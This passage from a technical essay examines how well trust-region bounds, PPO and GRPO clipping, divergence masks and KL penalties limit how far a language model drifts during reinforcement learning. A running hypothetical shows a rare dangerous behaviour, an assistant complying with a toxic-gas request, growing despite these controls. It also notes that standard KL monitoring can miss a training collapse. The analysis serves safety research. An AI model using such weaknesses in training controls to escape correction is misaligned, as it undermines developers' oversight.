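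No update with the assumed divergences can meet that condition. Subtracting ½ from every reward leaves the true difference between the policies and the surrogate's prediction unchanged, but it halves the largest absolute reward and therefore every bound in the table. The surrogate's error is then at most 2.05. The true gain is at most 0.05, the assumed TV between whole responses, so the surrogate's predicted gain is at most 2.1.

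The new bounds do help at smaller divergences. Pinsker-Marginal falls below 1 when the maximum token-level KL is below about 0.000003 nats, while the classical bound does so only below 0.00000006. Li and colleagues trained with much looser limits than either threshold. In one run they accepted responses whose largest token-level KL was up to 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in their table. Training stayed stable, even though their worst-case formulas give a bound of about 2,600 at that limit for 4,096 tokens.

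The guarantee also requires the maximum to hold in every context that the policies can reach. Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and rounding differences can make the two assign different probabilities to the same token even when the model's weights are identical. In an experiment with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that these differences were small on average but reached 1.0 for some tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that, for a model trained on several media, a token could have a probability above 0.4 in one program and as low as 0.01 in the other, while the rest of the response differed by about 0.001 per token. One such token puts α at 0.39 or more, which raises the T² bound for 4,096 tokens to about 5 million. Smaller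 updates would not solve this, because the numerical part of the mismatch stays roughly constant during training (*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Average divergence and token position

Qi and colleagues prove two bounds for rewards between −ξ and ξ. One is the T² bound with the maximum TV. The other uses U, the sum of the token-level TVs along a response, averaged over responses from the old policy:

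$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$$

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L - 4\xi\,U$$

The second bound holds because neither the true change in average reward nor the surrogate's prediction can exceed 2ξU in size, so they can differ by at most 4ξU. This bound doesn't contain the maximum token-level divergence. Li and colleagues write that every bound depends on that maximum, but this is true only of their own family of bounds. The second bound also doesn't contain a maximum advantage, as Achiam's average-divergence bound does, because it uses the limit on the reward instead.

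*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also replaces the maximum with an average, but its error term still grows roughly with T² times the square root of the average KL. At a realistic length of 4,096 tokens, with an average KL of 0.0001 nats and advantages of up to 1, that term is about 137,000. The second bound from Qi and colleagues is 116 for the same length and KL, with rewards of up to 1.

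Even so, 116 is far above 1, and the bound falls below 1 only if U is below 0.25. For 4,096 tokens, that means an average TV below about 0.00006 per token. Qi and colleagues used TV thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2 per token in experiments with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. If every token in a response of that length changed by 0.2, the linear bound would be about 13,000 and the T² bound about 21 million. Most tokens change far less than that, but a threshold of this size doesn't guarantee this.

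Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how the error depends on where in the response the policies differ. If ℓ is the largest TV allowed at any position, then

$$|\text{error}| \le 4\xi\,\ell \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)\,u_t$$

The weight T − t is the number of tokens that come after token t. In a 4,096-token response, a change at the first token has 4,095 times the weight of the same change at the second-to-last. A change at the last token has zero weight because no later change can combine with it. The first half of the response carries three quarters of the total weight.

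The training method therefore sets stricter limits for early tokens and also limits the average TV over every opening stretch of the response. If b is the limit on that average, the error is at most 2ξT(T−1)ℓb. A small b lowers the bound, but the bound still grows with T². With the settings used for Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 tokens and rewards of up to 1, the bound is about 360,000, assuming that training enforces both limits exactly. A uniform limit of 0.15 per token would give a bound of 2.9 million.

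The position weights were useful in practice despite these numbers. On competition mathematics problems, the method scored between 1.9 and 5.6 percentage points higher than the method of Qi and colleagues when both used the same divergence measure and basic threshold. The model did worse when Mao and colleagues assigned the same set of thresholds to positions at random, which supports the idea that early changes do more damage during training. But T − t weights the error of the surrogate, not the effect on behavior. Changing only the last token can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even though the surrogate predicts the effect of that change exactly.

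### Putting the missing ratios back

A developer can also reduce the error by restoring some of what the surrogate drops. In *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) multiply each token's term by the ratios of the next N − 1 tokens. This lowers the limit on the surrogate's error to 2ξ(T−N)(T−N+1)α². It also adds noise, because a product of many ratios varies widely from one response to the next, and their limit on the sampling error can grow exponentially with N. With 4,096 tokens, a maximum KL of 0.0001 and rewards of up to 1, N would have to be almost 4,000 to bring the limit on the surrogate's error below 1.

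*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the whole response as a single action. The constant in its bound depends only on the range of the reward, and the divergence is the KL between the two policies' distributions over whole responses, taken at the prompt where it is largest. Because no states follow the single action, the surrogate's expected value is exact, as in the toxic-gas example, and the only error is sampling noise. Response length still affects the bound, because this KL can grow in proportion to the length T.

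### How much the responses themselves can change

All the bounds so far limit the error of a prediction. They tell a developer whether old data can show that an update is an improvement. A safety argument usually needs the answer to another question, namely how much the probability of some kind of response can change. The TV between whole responses answers it directly, without a surrogate or advantages:

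$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{response}} \le \sqrt{K/2} \le \sqrt{T\delta/2}$$

For responses of 4,096 tokens and a maximum divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, K is at most 0.41 and the TV is at most 0.45. The probability of any kind of response, such as a refusal, a correct proof or a set of dangerous instructions, can therefore change by at most 45 percentage points. For the same update, the classical bound limits the surrogate error to 1,677. If K is 0.01, the probability can change by at most 7 percentage points, so a behavior that occurs in 1% of responses could then occur in at most about 8%.

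For a fixed KL per token, the limit grows only with the square root of the response's length. At 0.0001 nats per token, it reaches 1 at 20,000 tokens, and a response four times as long needs a quarter of the KL per token to keep the same limit. Adding up token-level TVs instead of KLs also gives a valid limit, U, which can be smaller than the KL-based limit when the change is confined to a few tokens. U is useless for small changes spread evenly over a long response, because a TV of 0.005 at each of 4,096 tokens adds up to about 20, while TV can't exceed 1.

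If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward can't change by more than the TV between the old and new policies' distributions over whole responses. The surrogate's error is therefore at most the size of the change it predicts plus that TV. If the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.05 and the TV is at most 0.45, the error is at most 0.5, far below the 35.0 of the Pinsker-Marginal bound. This doesn't show that the update helps, because the average reward could still fall by 0.45, but it does limit the loss, which the published bounds don't do at these settings.

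The limit of 0.45 also depends on a maximum over contexts, but a developer could enforce that maximum during generation. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) analyzes a mixture that takes its next token from one policy when the KL to a second policy is below a threshold, and from the second policy otherwise. The KL between the mixture's responses and the second policy's is at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens taken from the first. If the second policy is a model the developer has already tested, a threshold of 0.0001 would keep 4,096-token responses within the limit of 0.45 on any prompt. The developer would have to run both models at every token, and the mixture would lose whatever the new model had learned at the tokens where it differs most from the tested one.

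### Where the slack comes from

An update can be harmless even when its bound is above 1. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves a similar theorem in which each of an agent's turns counts as one action, and notes that the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary for improvement.

The bounds on the surrogate's error can be very loose. Suppose a response consists of 4,096 coin tosses and earns a reward of 1 if more than half are heads. The old policy tosses a fair coin, and the new policy writes heads with probability 0.50707 at every token. The KL is 0.0001 nats in every context, the value that Li and colleagues use. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.36 and the true gain is 0.32, so the error is 0.04. The classical bound permits an error about 40,000 times as large, and the Pinsker-Marginal bound permits one about 800 times as large. The limit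 on response-level change is much tighter. It allows the probability of any event to change by at most 0.45, and the largest actual change is an increase of 0.35, in the probability that a response has at least 2,063 heads.

Much of the slack in the bounds comes from the proofs allowing a token's advantage, the amount by which it changes the expected reward, to be as large as 1 in every context. In responses that the old policy writes to a given prompt, the average squared advantages add up to the variance of the reward, which is at most ¼, so the root-mean-square advantage over 4,096 tokens is at most 0.008. A general bound can't use this figure because the new policy may reach contexts where the old policy's advantages are much larger, as it does in the two-state trap.

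The proofs also add up the absolute values of the errors at each position, which amounts to assuming that every error has the same sign. In a real response, the surrogate may overestimate the effect of some changes and underestimate the effect of others, in which case part of the error cancels. Bounds that use only a maximum treat every token as if it changed as much as the worst one, but in the measurements from *LongCat-Next*, one token differed by about 0.4 and the rest by about 0.001.

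The true gap is the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the new policy's actual average reward. Yoon and colleagues calculated both exactly for a toy model with three possible tokens and seven-token responses, which was feasible because there are only 2,187 such responses. The reward depended on whether a certain pattern appeared in order. As N increased, the surrogate's prediction approached the true value, but the variance of its estimate rose.

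For a full-sized model, the developer can check the surrogate's error by estimating the surrogate from the old policy's responses and comparing it with the average reward of new responses from the updated policy. With 10,000 independent responses and a reward between 0 and 1, the standard error of that average is at most 0.005. The experiments by Li, Qi and Mao and their colleagues track benchmark scores and training stability, which show whether a method works but not the size of the surrogate's error. Making the comparison after each update would show whether the error is typically closer to 0.04 or to 1, at least for the prompts in the sample.

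## Whether training algorithms keep successive policies close

All of these bounds assume that successive policies are already close. Schulman and others introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017 as a substitute for TRPO that takes less computation, and it is the standard algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. For each action in the recorded data, PPO uses only the ratio ρ of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, and it doesn't compute a divergence.

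### How ratio clipping works

If A is the action's estimated advantage, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. If an action was better than average, making it more likely raises the objective until ρ reaches 1.2. Above that, the objective is flat and the action adds nothing to the gradient. For an action that was worse than average, the objective is flat below 0.8. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when a ratio has moved the wrong way, so if a bad action has become 1.5 times as likely, its gradient still pushes the probability down.

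A flat objective stops rewarding changes that move the ratio further, but it doesn't keep the ratio from moving or pull it back. Every ratio starts at 1, so PPO's first step on a new batch is the same as a step without clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the size of this step depends on the optimizer and the slope of the objective, and that the step can move the policy arbitrarily far. Later steps can push a ratio further out even after its own gradient has vanished, because all actions share the network's parameters. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that this happens with small steps whenever the gradient from the whole batch points in a direction that moves the ratio outward. In the paper's experiments, this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

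Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice for training language models to reason, estimates advantages differently but uses the same clipping rule to keep successive policies close. It samples several responses to each prompt and uses a response's reward minus the group's average as the advantage of every token in that response.

### What happened to the ratios in training

Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots on six tasks with an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task, and on three tasks more than 30% of the ratios ended outside the range.

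They also proved that keeping the ratio in range would not limit the KL divergence. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the recorded action is the first. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the recorded action's ratio is exactly 1, but the old-weighted KL is infinite. This can happen because PPO checks only the recorded action. If the ratios of all actions stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, TV could not exceed 0.1 and the old-weighted KL could not exceed about 0.02 nats.

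Their alternative checks the KL divergence between the old and new policies in each recorded state. When the divergence exceeds a limit, it adds a penalty that pushes the new policy back toward the old one. Average rewards were about 15% higher than PPO's for a hopping robot and 25% higher for a walking one, but slightly lower for a swimming one.

Engstrom and colleagues compared TRPO with two versions of PPO on a simulated humanoid. One was the standard program, which makes nine additions to the core algorithm, such as rescaled rewards and a falling learning rate, and the other left these out. Both versions consistently broke the ratio limit, yet their mean KL stayed small by the standard of TRPO's limit of 0.07 nats. The results were much the same on state-action pairs held out from training. During training, the mean KL rose in the stripped-down version, but in the standard one it peaked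 halfway and then fell. Both versions clip in the same way, so something other than clipping affected how far the policy moved.

The two groups got different results without clipping. Wang and colleagues found that performance failed on every task. Engstrom and colleagues found that it often stayed close to standard PPO's. Without clipping, the reward was 831 on the humanoid and 2,867 on the walker, compared with 806 and 3,292 for standard PPO. Tuning probably explains much of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings after removing the clip and arrived at policy learning rates five to seven and a half times lower than standard PPO's, which also keeps successive policies close.

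Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, question whether these methods work because they keep successive policies close. On the hopper task, standard PPO made ten passes over each batch and consistently exceeded the ratio limit. Single-pass PPO and a basic policy-gradient method without clipping both stayed within the limit but performed worse. Their explanation is that extra passes also train the network that estimates state values, which makes the advantages more accurate. When they gave the basic method more value updates and changed nothing else, it matched or beat PPO on the standard robot tasks. They also note that TRPO's practical algorithm always takes the largest step its limit allows, whereas the theory supports small steps.

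This is good evidence that reward on robot tasks is a poor indicator of whether an algorithm enforced a trust region. The evidence doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which has no value network to improve.

### Clipping and language-model vocabularies

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very improbable. Qi and colleagues show what clipping does in this setting with two tokens:

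| Old → new probability | Ratio | Change in probability | Within 0.8 to 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | no |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.19 | yes |

PPO clips the first change but not the second, although the second moves 19 times as much probability. The total variation distance between two next-token distributions equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, so PPO in effect estimates this distance from a single sampled token.

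Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) replaces PPO's clipping rule. It drops a token's gradient only if the update would move the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one further from 1 and the estimated divergence at that position exceeds a threshold. Storing full distributions over the vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's own probability. Another version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and groups the rest into a single category. Neither estimate can exceed the true total variation distance (TV).

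In one test, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse. Blocking updates that had cut the probability of a token from a badly scored response by more than 0.5 was enough, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The updates blocked at 0.5 made up at most 0.5% of the total, so they would barely have affected an average over all tokens.

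DPPO is better than PPO for learning mathematics, but it is much more permissive when a rare unsafe behavior starts to become common. Suppose an update begins to raise the toxic-gas assistant's probability of complying from 0.001, and the first token determines whether it complies. If the batch contains a compliant response with a positive advantage, PPO stops rewarding the increase at 0.0012, while DPPO with a threshold of 0.15 allows it to continue to about 0.15. PPO's clipping is still only a partial safeguard. The old policy complies once in 1,000 attempts, so most batches contain no compliant response to clip, and updates on other text can still change the probability.

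### Masks over whole responses and opening stretches

Li and colleagues argue that dropping single tokens from the update is not enough, because the two policies remain equally far apart and the response's other tokens still contribute to it. Their method, trust region masking, discards the entire response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. A variant tests the average KL over the response.

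One experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and tested on problems from the AIME, an American competition. Training was stable when either the maximum divergence was limited to 0.05 nats or the average to 0.001 nats. When these limits were doubled, neither kept training stable alone, but the two together did. PPO's clipping made training less stable in this experiment than weighting each token by its probability ratio without clipping.

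Discarding a response doesn't bring the policies closer either, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The mask only removes responses if the divergence exceeds the limit in some reachable context, and then their main guarantee doesn't apply. They suggest checking that the acceptance rate stays above 70%. Even a 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence about rare contexts. If the mask accepts all of 10,000 sampled responses, up to about 0.03% of responses could still violate the limit (at 95% confidence). The mask also discards longer responses more often. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask would discard about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 80% of 16,000-token ones.

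Mao and colleagues return to masking individual tokens. To enforce their limit on the average TV of every opening stretch of a response, they use a running budget that reduces a token's allowance when earlier tokens have used more than their share. With their settings for one small model, the basic limit is a TV of 0.15 and the budget grows by 0.015 per token. If every token had a TV of 0.03, the first nine would pass and the mask would start blocking outward updates at the tenth. The basic limit rises gradually, to about 0.19 by the end of the response.

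Their comparison covers all of these methods on four Qwen3 models. The scores are percentages on three years of AIME problems, taken at each method's best point within the same training period:

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (ratio clipping) | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO (divergence at each token) | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Whole-response mask, maximum KL | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
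| Whole-response mask, average KL | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| Running budget | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The rule closest to the theory, which takes the maximum over all tokens, did worst on the largest model. That run also allowed the longest responses, up to 16,000 tokens, so the bias against long responses may partly explain the result.

The table shows which masks help a model learn mathematics, but not whether any of them enforces its threshold. Their design suggests that they don't, because each one, like PPO's clip, removes gradients without pulling the policy back. Wang and colleagues tried clipping triggered by KL in 2019 and, for this reason, classed it as unbounded until they added the penalty.

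### Two programs, two policies

The program that generates responses and the one used for training can compute different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights, because they add the same numbers in different orders and computers round after each addition. The difference can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a small rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model selects. Li and colleagues describe cases where this moves a token's probability between 0.9 and about 0.001.

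The ratio that matters for the trust region therefore has two factors, which *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates. The update ratio compares the training program's new and old probabilities. The mismatch ratio compares the training program's old probability with the generating program's. An algorithm that clips only the update ratio doesn't account for the mismatch ratio. An otherwise stable DPPO run collapsed when Qi and colleagues left out the mismatch by measuring divergence from the training program's old policy instead of from the policy that generated the responses.

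*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates the effect of the mismatch by comparing an ordinary generating program with one whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and no clipping, the matched run reached a training reward of 0.753. The ordinary run rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, and its reward on AIME problems dropped from 0.293 to 0.067. Only the generating program differed between the runs, so the mismatch caused the collapse.

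The usual monitoring can miss this. When a small model was trained with GRPO, its reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the estimated KL stayed close to that of the healthy run. The estimate left out the mismatch because it compared the training program's new policy with its own old policy.

Mismatch also arises when systems save time by generating responses with an earlier version of the model while training continues. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tests an extreme case, in which a small model trained on arithmetic puzzles for 40 updates while its initial weights generated all the responses. PPO computed its ratios relative to the policy just before each batch, so nothing limited the total distance from the policy that generated the responses. Accuracy fell from 8.2% to zero, while training on fresh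 responses raised it to 46.5%. Accuracy reached 31.7% with a correction that clips ratios computed relative to the generating weights and refreshes those weights when the ratios become too uneven. With a larger model, the refreshes also prevented collapses that did not show up in the KL divergence averaged over the old policy's contexts.

Engineers can remove the numerical part of the mismatch. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) makes the training and generating programs perform the same arithmetic in the same order, which gave identical probabilities and raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 0.60 to 0.73. Enforcing the same order slows computation. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists partial remedies, including using a number format with finer rounding and making the training program reuse the generating program's choice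 of subnetworks. Without an exact match, a divergence computed in the training program describes a slightly different policy from the one people use, because deployed models run on generating software.

### Greedy choices and policy churn

The mismatch can also change which words a model writes. In one example from the *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch* experiments, a model was working on a competition problem and always wrote its most likely token. After "The problem states", the program generating the text produced "that". The training program, using the same weights, gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

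Greedy selection, which always takes the most likely action, can turn a tiny shift in probability into a complete change of action. If two actions have probabilities 0.501 and 0.499 and an update swaps them, the TV is 0.002 and the KL is about 0.000008 nats. But the greedy policy switches entirely from one action to the other, so the TV between the old and new greedy policies is 1. A TV limit on the underlying probabilities rules out a switch only where the top action leads by more than twice the limit. With a limit of 0.01, an update could displace a top action that leads by 0.015 but not one that leads by 0.03.

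Throughout training, a deep Q-network (DQN) agent estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the greedy action changes on 15 Atari games. They compared the network with a copy from one update earlier, on states from the agent's stored experience. A single gradient update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. Over the ten million updates of a full run, this adds up to about a million changes per state. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000.

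Most of this churn did not improve the policy. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after performance had stopped rising. Most of the switches were not between actions with the same effect, either. Churn did help the agents explore. Many still learned well without deliberately random actions, but performance often collapsed when Schaul and colleagues also removed most of the churn.

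These figures come from DQN, which has no trust region, so they don't show that trust regions fail. DQN updates its value estimates, and nothing limits how much the resulting policy changes. When two actions have nearly equal values, a small error in either estimate can reverse the choice. A method that widens the gaps between values reduced churn substantially. PPO and TRPO adjust the action probabilities directly, so a small step normally produces a small change in how often the agent takes each action. That advantage shrinks if the trained policy is then run greedily.

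One cause of churn, the use of a deep network, applies to both kinds of method. Each update of the simpler Atari agent used only 32 recorded transitions, yet it changed the greedy action in about 9% of the states sampled. Churn dropped sharply when Schaul and colleagues trained only a linear function instead of the full deep network, which suggests that the deep network was spreading each update to states outside the batch. PPO and GRPO also train deep networks, and their clipping rules apply only to the states and actions in the batch.

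## KL penalties toward a reference model and drift over many updates

Clipping and masking compare the new policy with the one that generated the latest batch of data. That old policy changes from batch to batch, so even perfect enforcement would limit only each step, not the distance a model covers over thousands of steps. The KL penalty in RLHF addresses this, because the reference model usually stays frozen while training keeps refreshing the old policy, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains. (That paper calls the new-weighted KL "forward", not "reverse".)

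### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt x, the objective is the average reward minus β times the new-weighted KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The KL penalty subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves 1 nat away from the reference must get at least 0.1 more reward on average to offset the penalty. Lambert derives the optimal policy for this penalized objective in three steps.

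1. Write the KL as an average log-ratio and divide the objective by −β. Maximizing the objective is then the same as minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β.
2. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into the log-ratio between π and π_ref·exp(r/β). The second quantity doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), turns it into a proper distribution, π*.
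3. The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL is never negative, so the minimum is at π = π*.

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy under the KL penalty is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted according to its reward. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that two responses with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. If the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests, and 1% of the reference model's passing programs contain a security hole, then 1% of the optimal policy's passing programs do too.

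If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy under the KL penalty. Language models usually give a response a tiny probability rather than zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this probability can be astronomically small for a whole response.

### How much more likely a response can become

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, so it lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(r/β). If the rewards on a prompt span a range R, it follows that

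$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}$$

The same limits apply to any set of responses, such as all those that comply with a dangerous request. This is a limit on max-divergence, which a limit on KL alone doesn't provide. How useful it is depends almost entirely on β:

| β | Largest possible factor for R = 1 | Highest optimal probability of a behavior that starts at one in a million |
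|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | about 490 million | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

In the toxic-gas example, suppose a faulty reward model scores compliance 1 point above refusal. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy complies with probability 0.96, up from 0.001. To keep that probability at or below 0.01, β would have to be at least 0.43.

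The scale of the reward matters as much as β, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most ½, so the penalty is at most half as strong, relative to the reward, as it would be without the division. It is weaker still on prompts where nearly all responses get the same reward.

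When the reward is 0 or 1, a second limit applies that doesn't depend on β. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on giving a correct answer, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability p, no response can therefore become more than 1/p times as likely as under the reference. If p is 20%, that is a factor of five, far below e^(1/β) at the small values of β that developers use for reasoning models. The limit is weak on the hardest prompts, where p is small.

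### Where the limit fails

These ratio limits describe the exact optimum. Computing it for a language model would require enumerating every response, so training instead samples responses and makes many small updates. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train to convergence.

A policy can be very close to optimal and still far exceed the limit. It follows from the third step of the derivation that a policy's objective is exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*) below the maximum. Suppose the reward is the same for every response to a prompt, so that the optimal policy equals the reference, and the reference shows some behavior with probability one in a billion. At β = 0.1, raising that probability to 0.0008 lowers the objective by only 0.001. The behavior is then 800,000 times as likely as in the reference, although the limit for the optimal policy is 22,000 times.

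A weaker guarantee holds during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, and assumes exact gradient ascent from the reference model. The objective then never falls below its starting value, so the KL from the reference can't exceed the gain in average reward divided by β. With a gain of 0.05 and β = 0.1, the KL is at most 0.5 nats. This bound applies to the KL averaged over the training prompts, not to probability ratios. Real training uses noisy gradients, which can lower the objective.

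The objective includes only training prompts, so a policy can be exactly optimal and still behave in any way on other prompts. The objective also barely limits behavior on rare training prompts. If the toxic-gas request makes up one training prompt in a million, raising compliance from 0.001 to 0.99 lowers the objective by only 0.0000007 at β = 0.1.

How the penalty is implemented can also change its effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes adding an estimate of the KL directly to the training loss. For each sample, the estimate is w − log w − 1, where w is the reference's probability divided by the new policy's. When the samples come from the new policy, the estimate averages to the new-weighted KL, but its gradient averages to that of the *old-weighted* KL at each token. This is because differentiating the estimate ignores how a change in the policy alters which tokens it samples. The old-weighted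 KL hardly penalizes new behavior. For a single decision at β = 0.1, if a one-in-a-million behavior is worth 1 extra point, its optimal probability is about 90% under the old-weighted KL, compared with 2.2% under the new-weighted KL.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several ways of applying the penalty when training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at β = 0.1. Every version with unbiased gradients achieved higher accuracy than the one that adds this estimate only to the loss. This comparison doesn't show whether the biased version lets rare behaviors grow in practice.

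### Penalties and hard limits

A large enough reward can outweigh the KL penalty for any finite divergence, so the penalty doesn't limit how far the policy can move. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had this problem when they trained a language model with PPO in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty had little effect, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the model from learning anything. They instead designed a network that takes a KL budget as an input and can't exceed it. The network's structure enforces the budget even on unfamiliar inputs, which a penalty in the training objective can't do.

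An adaptive penalty lies between the two. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes how researchers in the first work on RLHF for language models chose a target KL and adjusted β to reach it. β rose by up to 2% per update when the KL was above the target and fell when it was below. Runs with different random seeds ended at the same KL, which made them easier to compare. Most developers have since returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

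Some methods penalize divergence from the previous policy instead of from a fixed reference model. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, penalizes the old-weighted KL from the old policy and adapts the coefficient toward a target of 0.01. Such a penalty makes training steadier, but it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from where training started. With the new-weighted form, each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of a preferred behavior by up to another factor of e^(R/β). Over enough rounds the policy approaches the one with the highest reward, and β affects only how long that takes.

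### How small steps add up

Total variation distance (TV) obeys the triangle inequality, so the TV between the first and last policies is at most the sum of the TVs between successive policies. If each of n updates has a TV of at most α, the TV between the first and last policies is at most nα. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. For this bound to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 between the first and last policies over that many updates, α would have to be below 0.00001.

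KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the KL between the first and last policies can exceed the sum of the KLs between successive policies. Small KL divergences grow roughly with the square of the distance the policy moves. If 100 updates of 0.0001 nats each all push in the same direction, the steps sum to 0.01 nats, but the KL between the first and last policies can be about 1 nat. It is much smaller if the updates partly cancel, but a reward that consistently favors some behavior pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

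The gap is especially wide for rare events. Suppose an event has probability one in a million and its probability doubles in each of 13 updates:

| | Probability of the event | New-weighted KL of this step | New-weighted KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0001% | – | 0 |
| After 1 doubling | 0.0002% | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |
| After 7 doublings | 0.0128% | 0.000025 | 0.0005 |
| After 13 doublings | 0.82% | 0.0016 | 0.066 |

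The KL divergences of the 13 steps sum to about 0.003 nats, and the KL divergence from the start is about 20 times as large. Every step would be well within TRPO's limit of 0.01 nats. Six more doublings would raise the event's probability to 52%.

If ratio clipping at 1.2 worked as intended, it would slow this down, but the same rise would still take only 50 batches. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, the developers set the clipping parameter ε to 10, so PPO-style clipping began only when a ratio exceeded 11. An elevenfold increase per batch would produce the same rise in four batches. The developers reported that a lower ε could remove the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

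A penalty toward a fixed reference applies to the whole 0.066 nats. Whether it stops the rise depends on the reward. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.0066, while an event worth 1 extra point adds 0.0082 to the average reward, so the optimizer would still gain by raising the event's probability to the 2.2% in the earlier table.

### Resetting the reference

Developers of reasoning models sometimes replace the reference with a recent version of the model being trained. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, the reweightings multiply, and after n stages the policy is

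$$\pi_n(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(n\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

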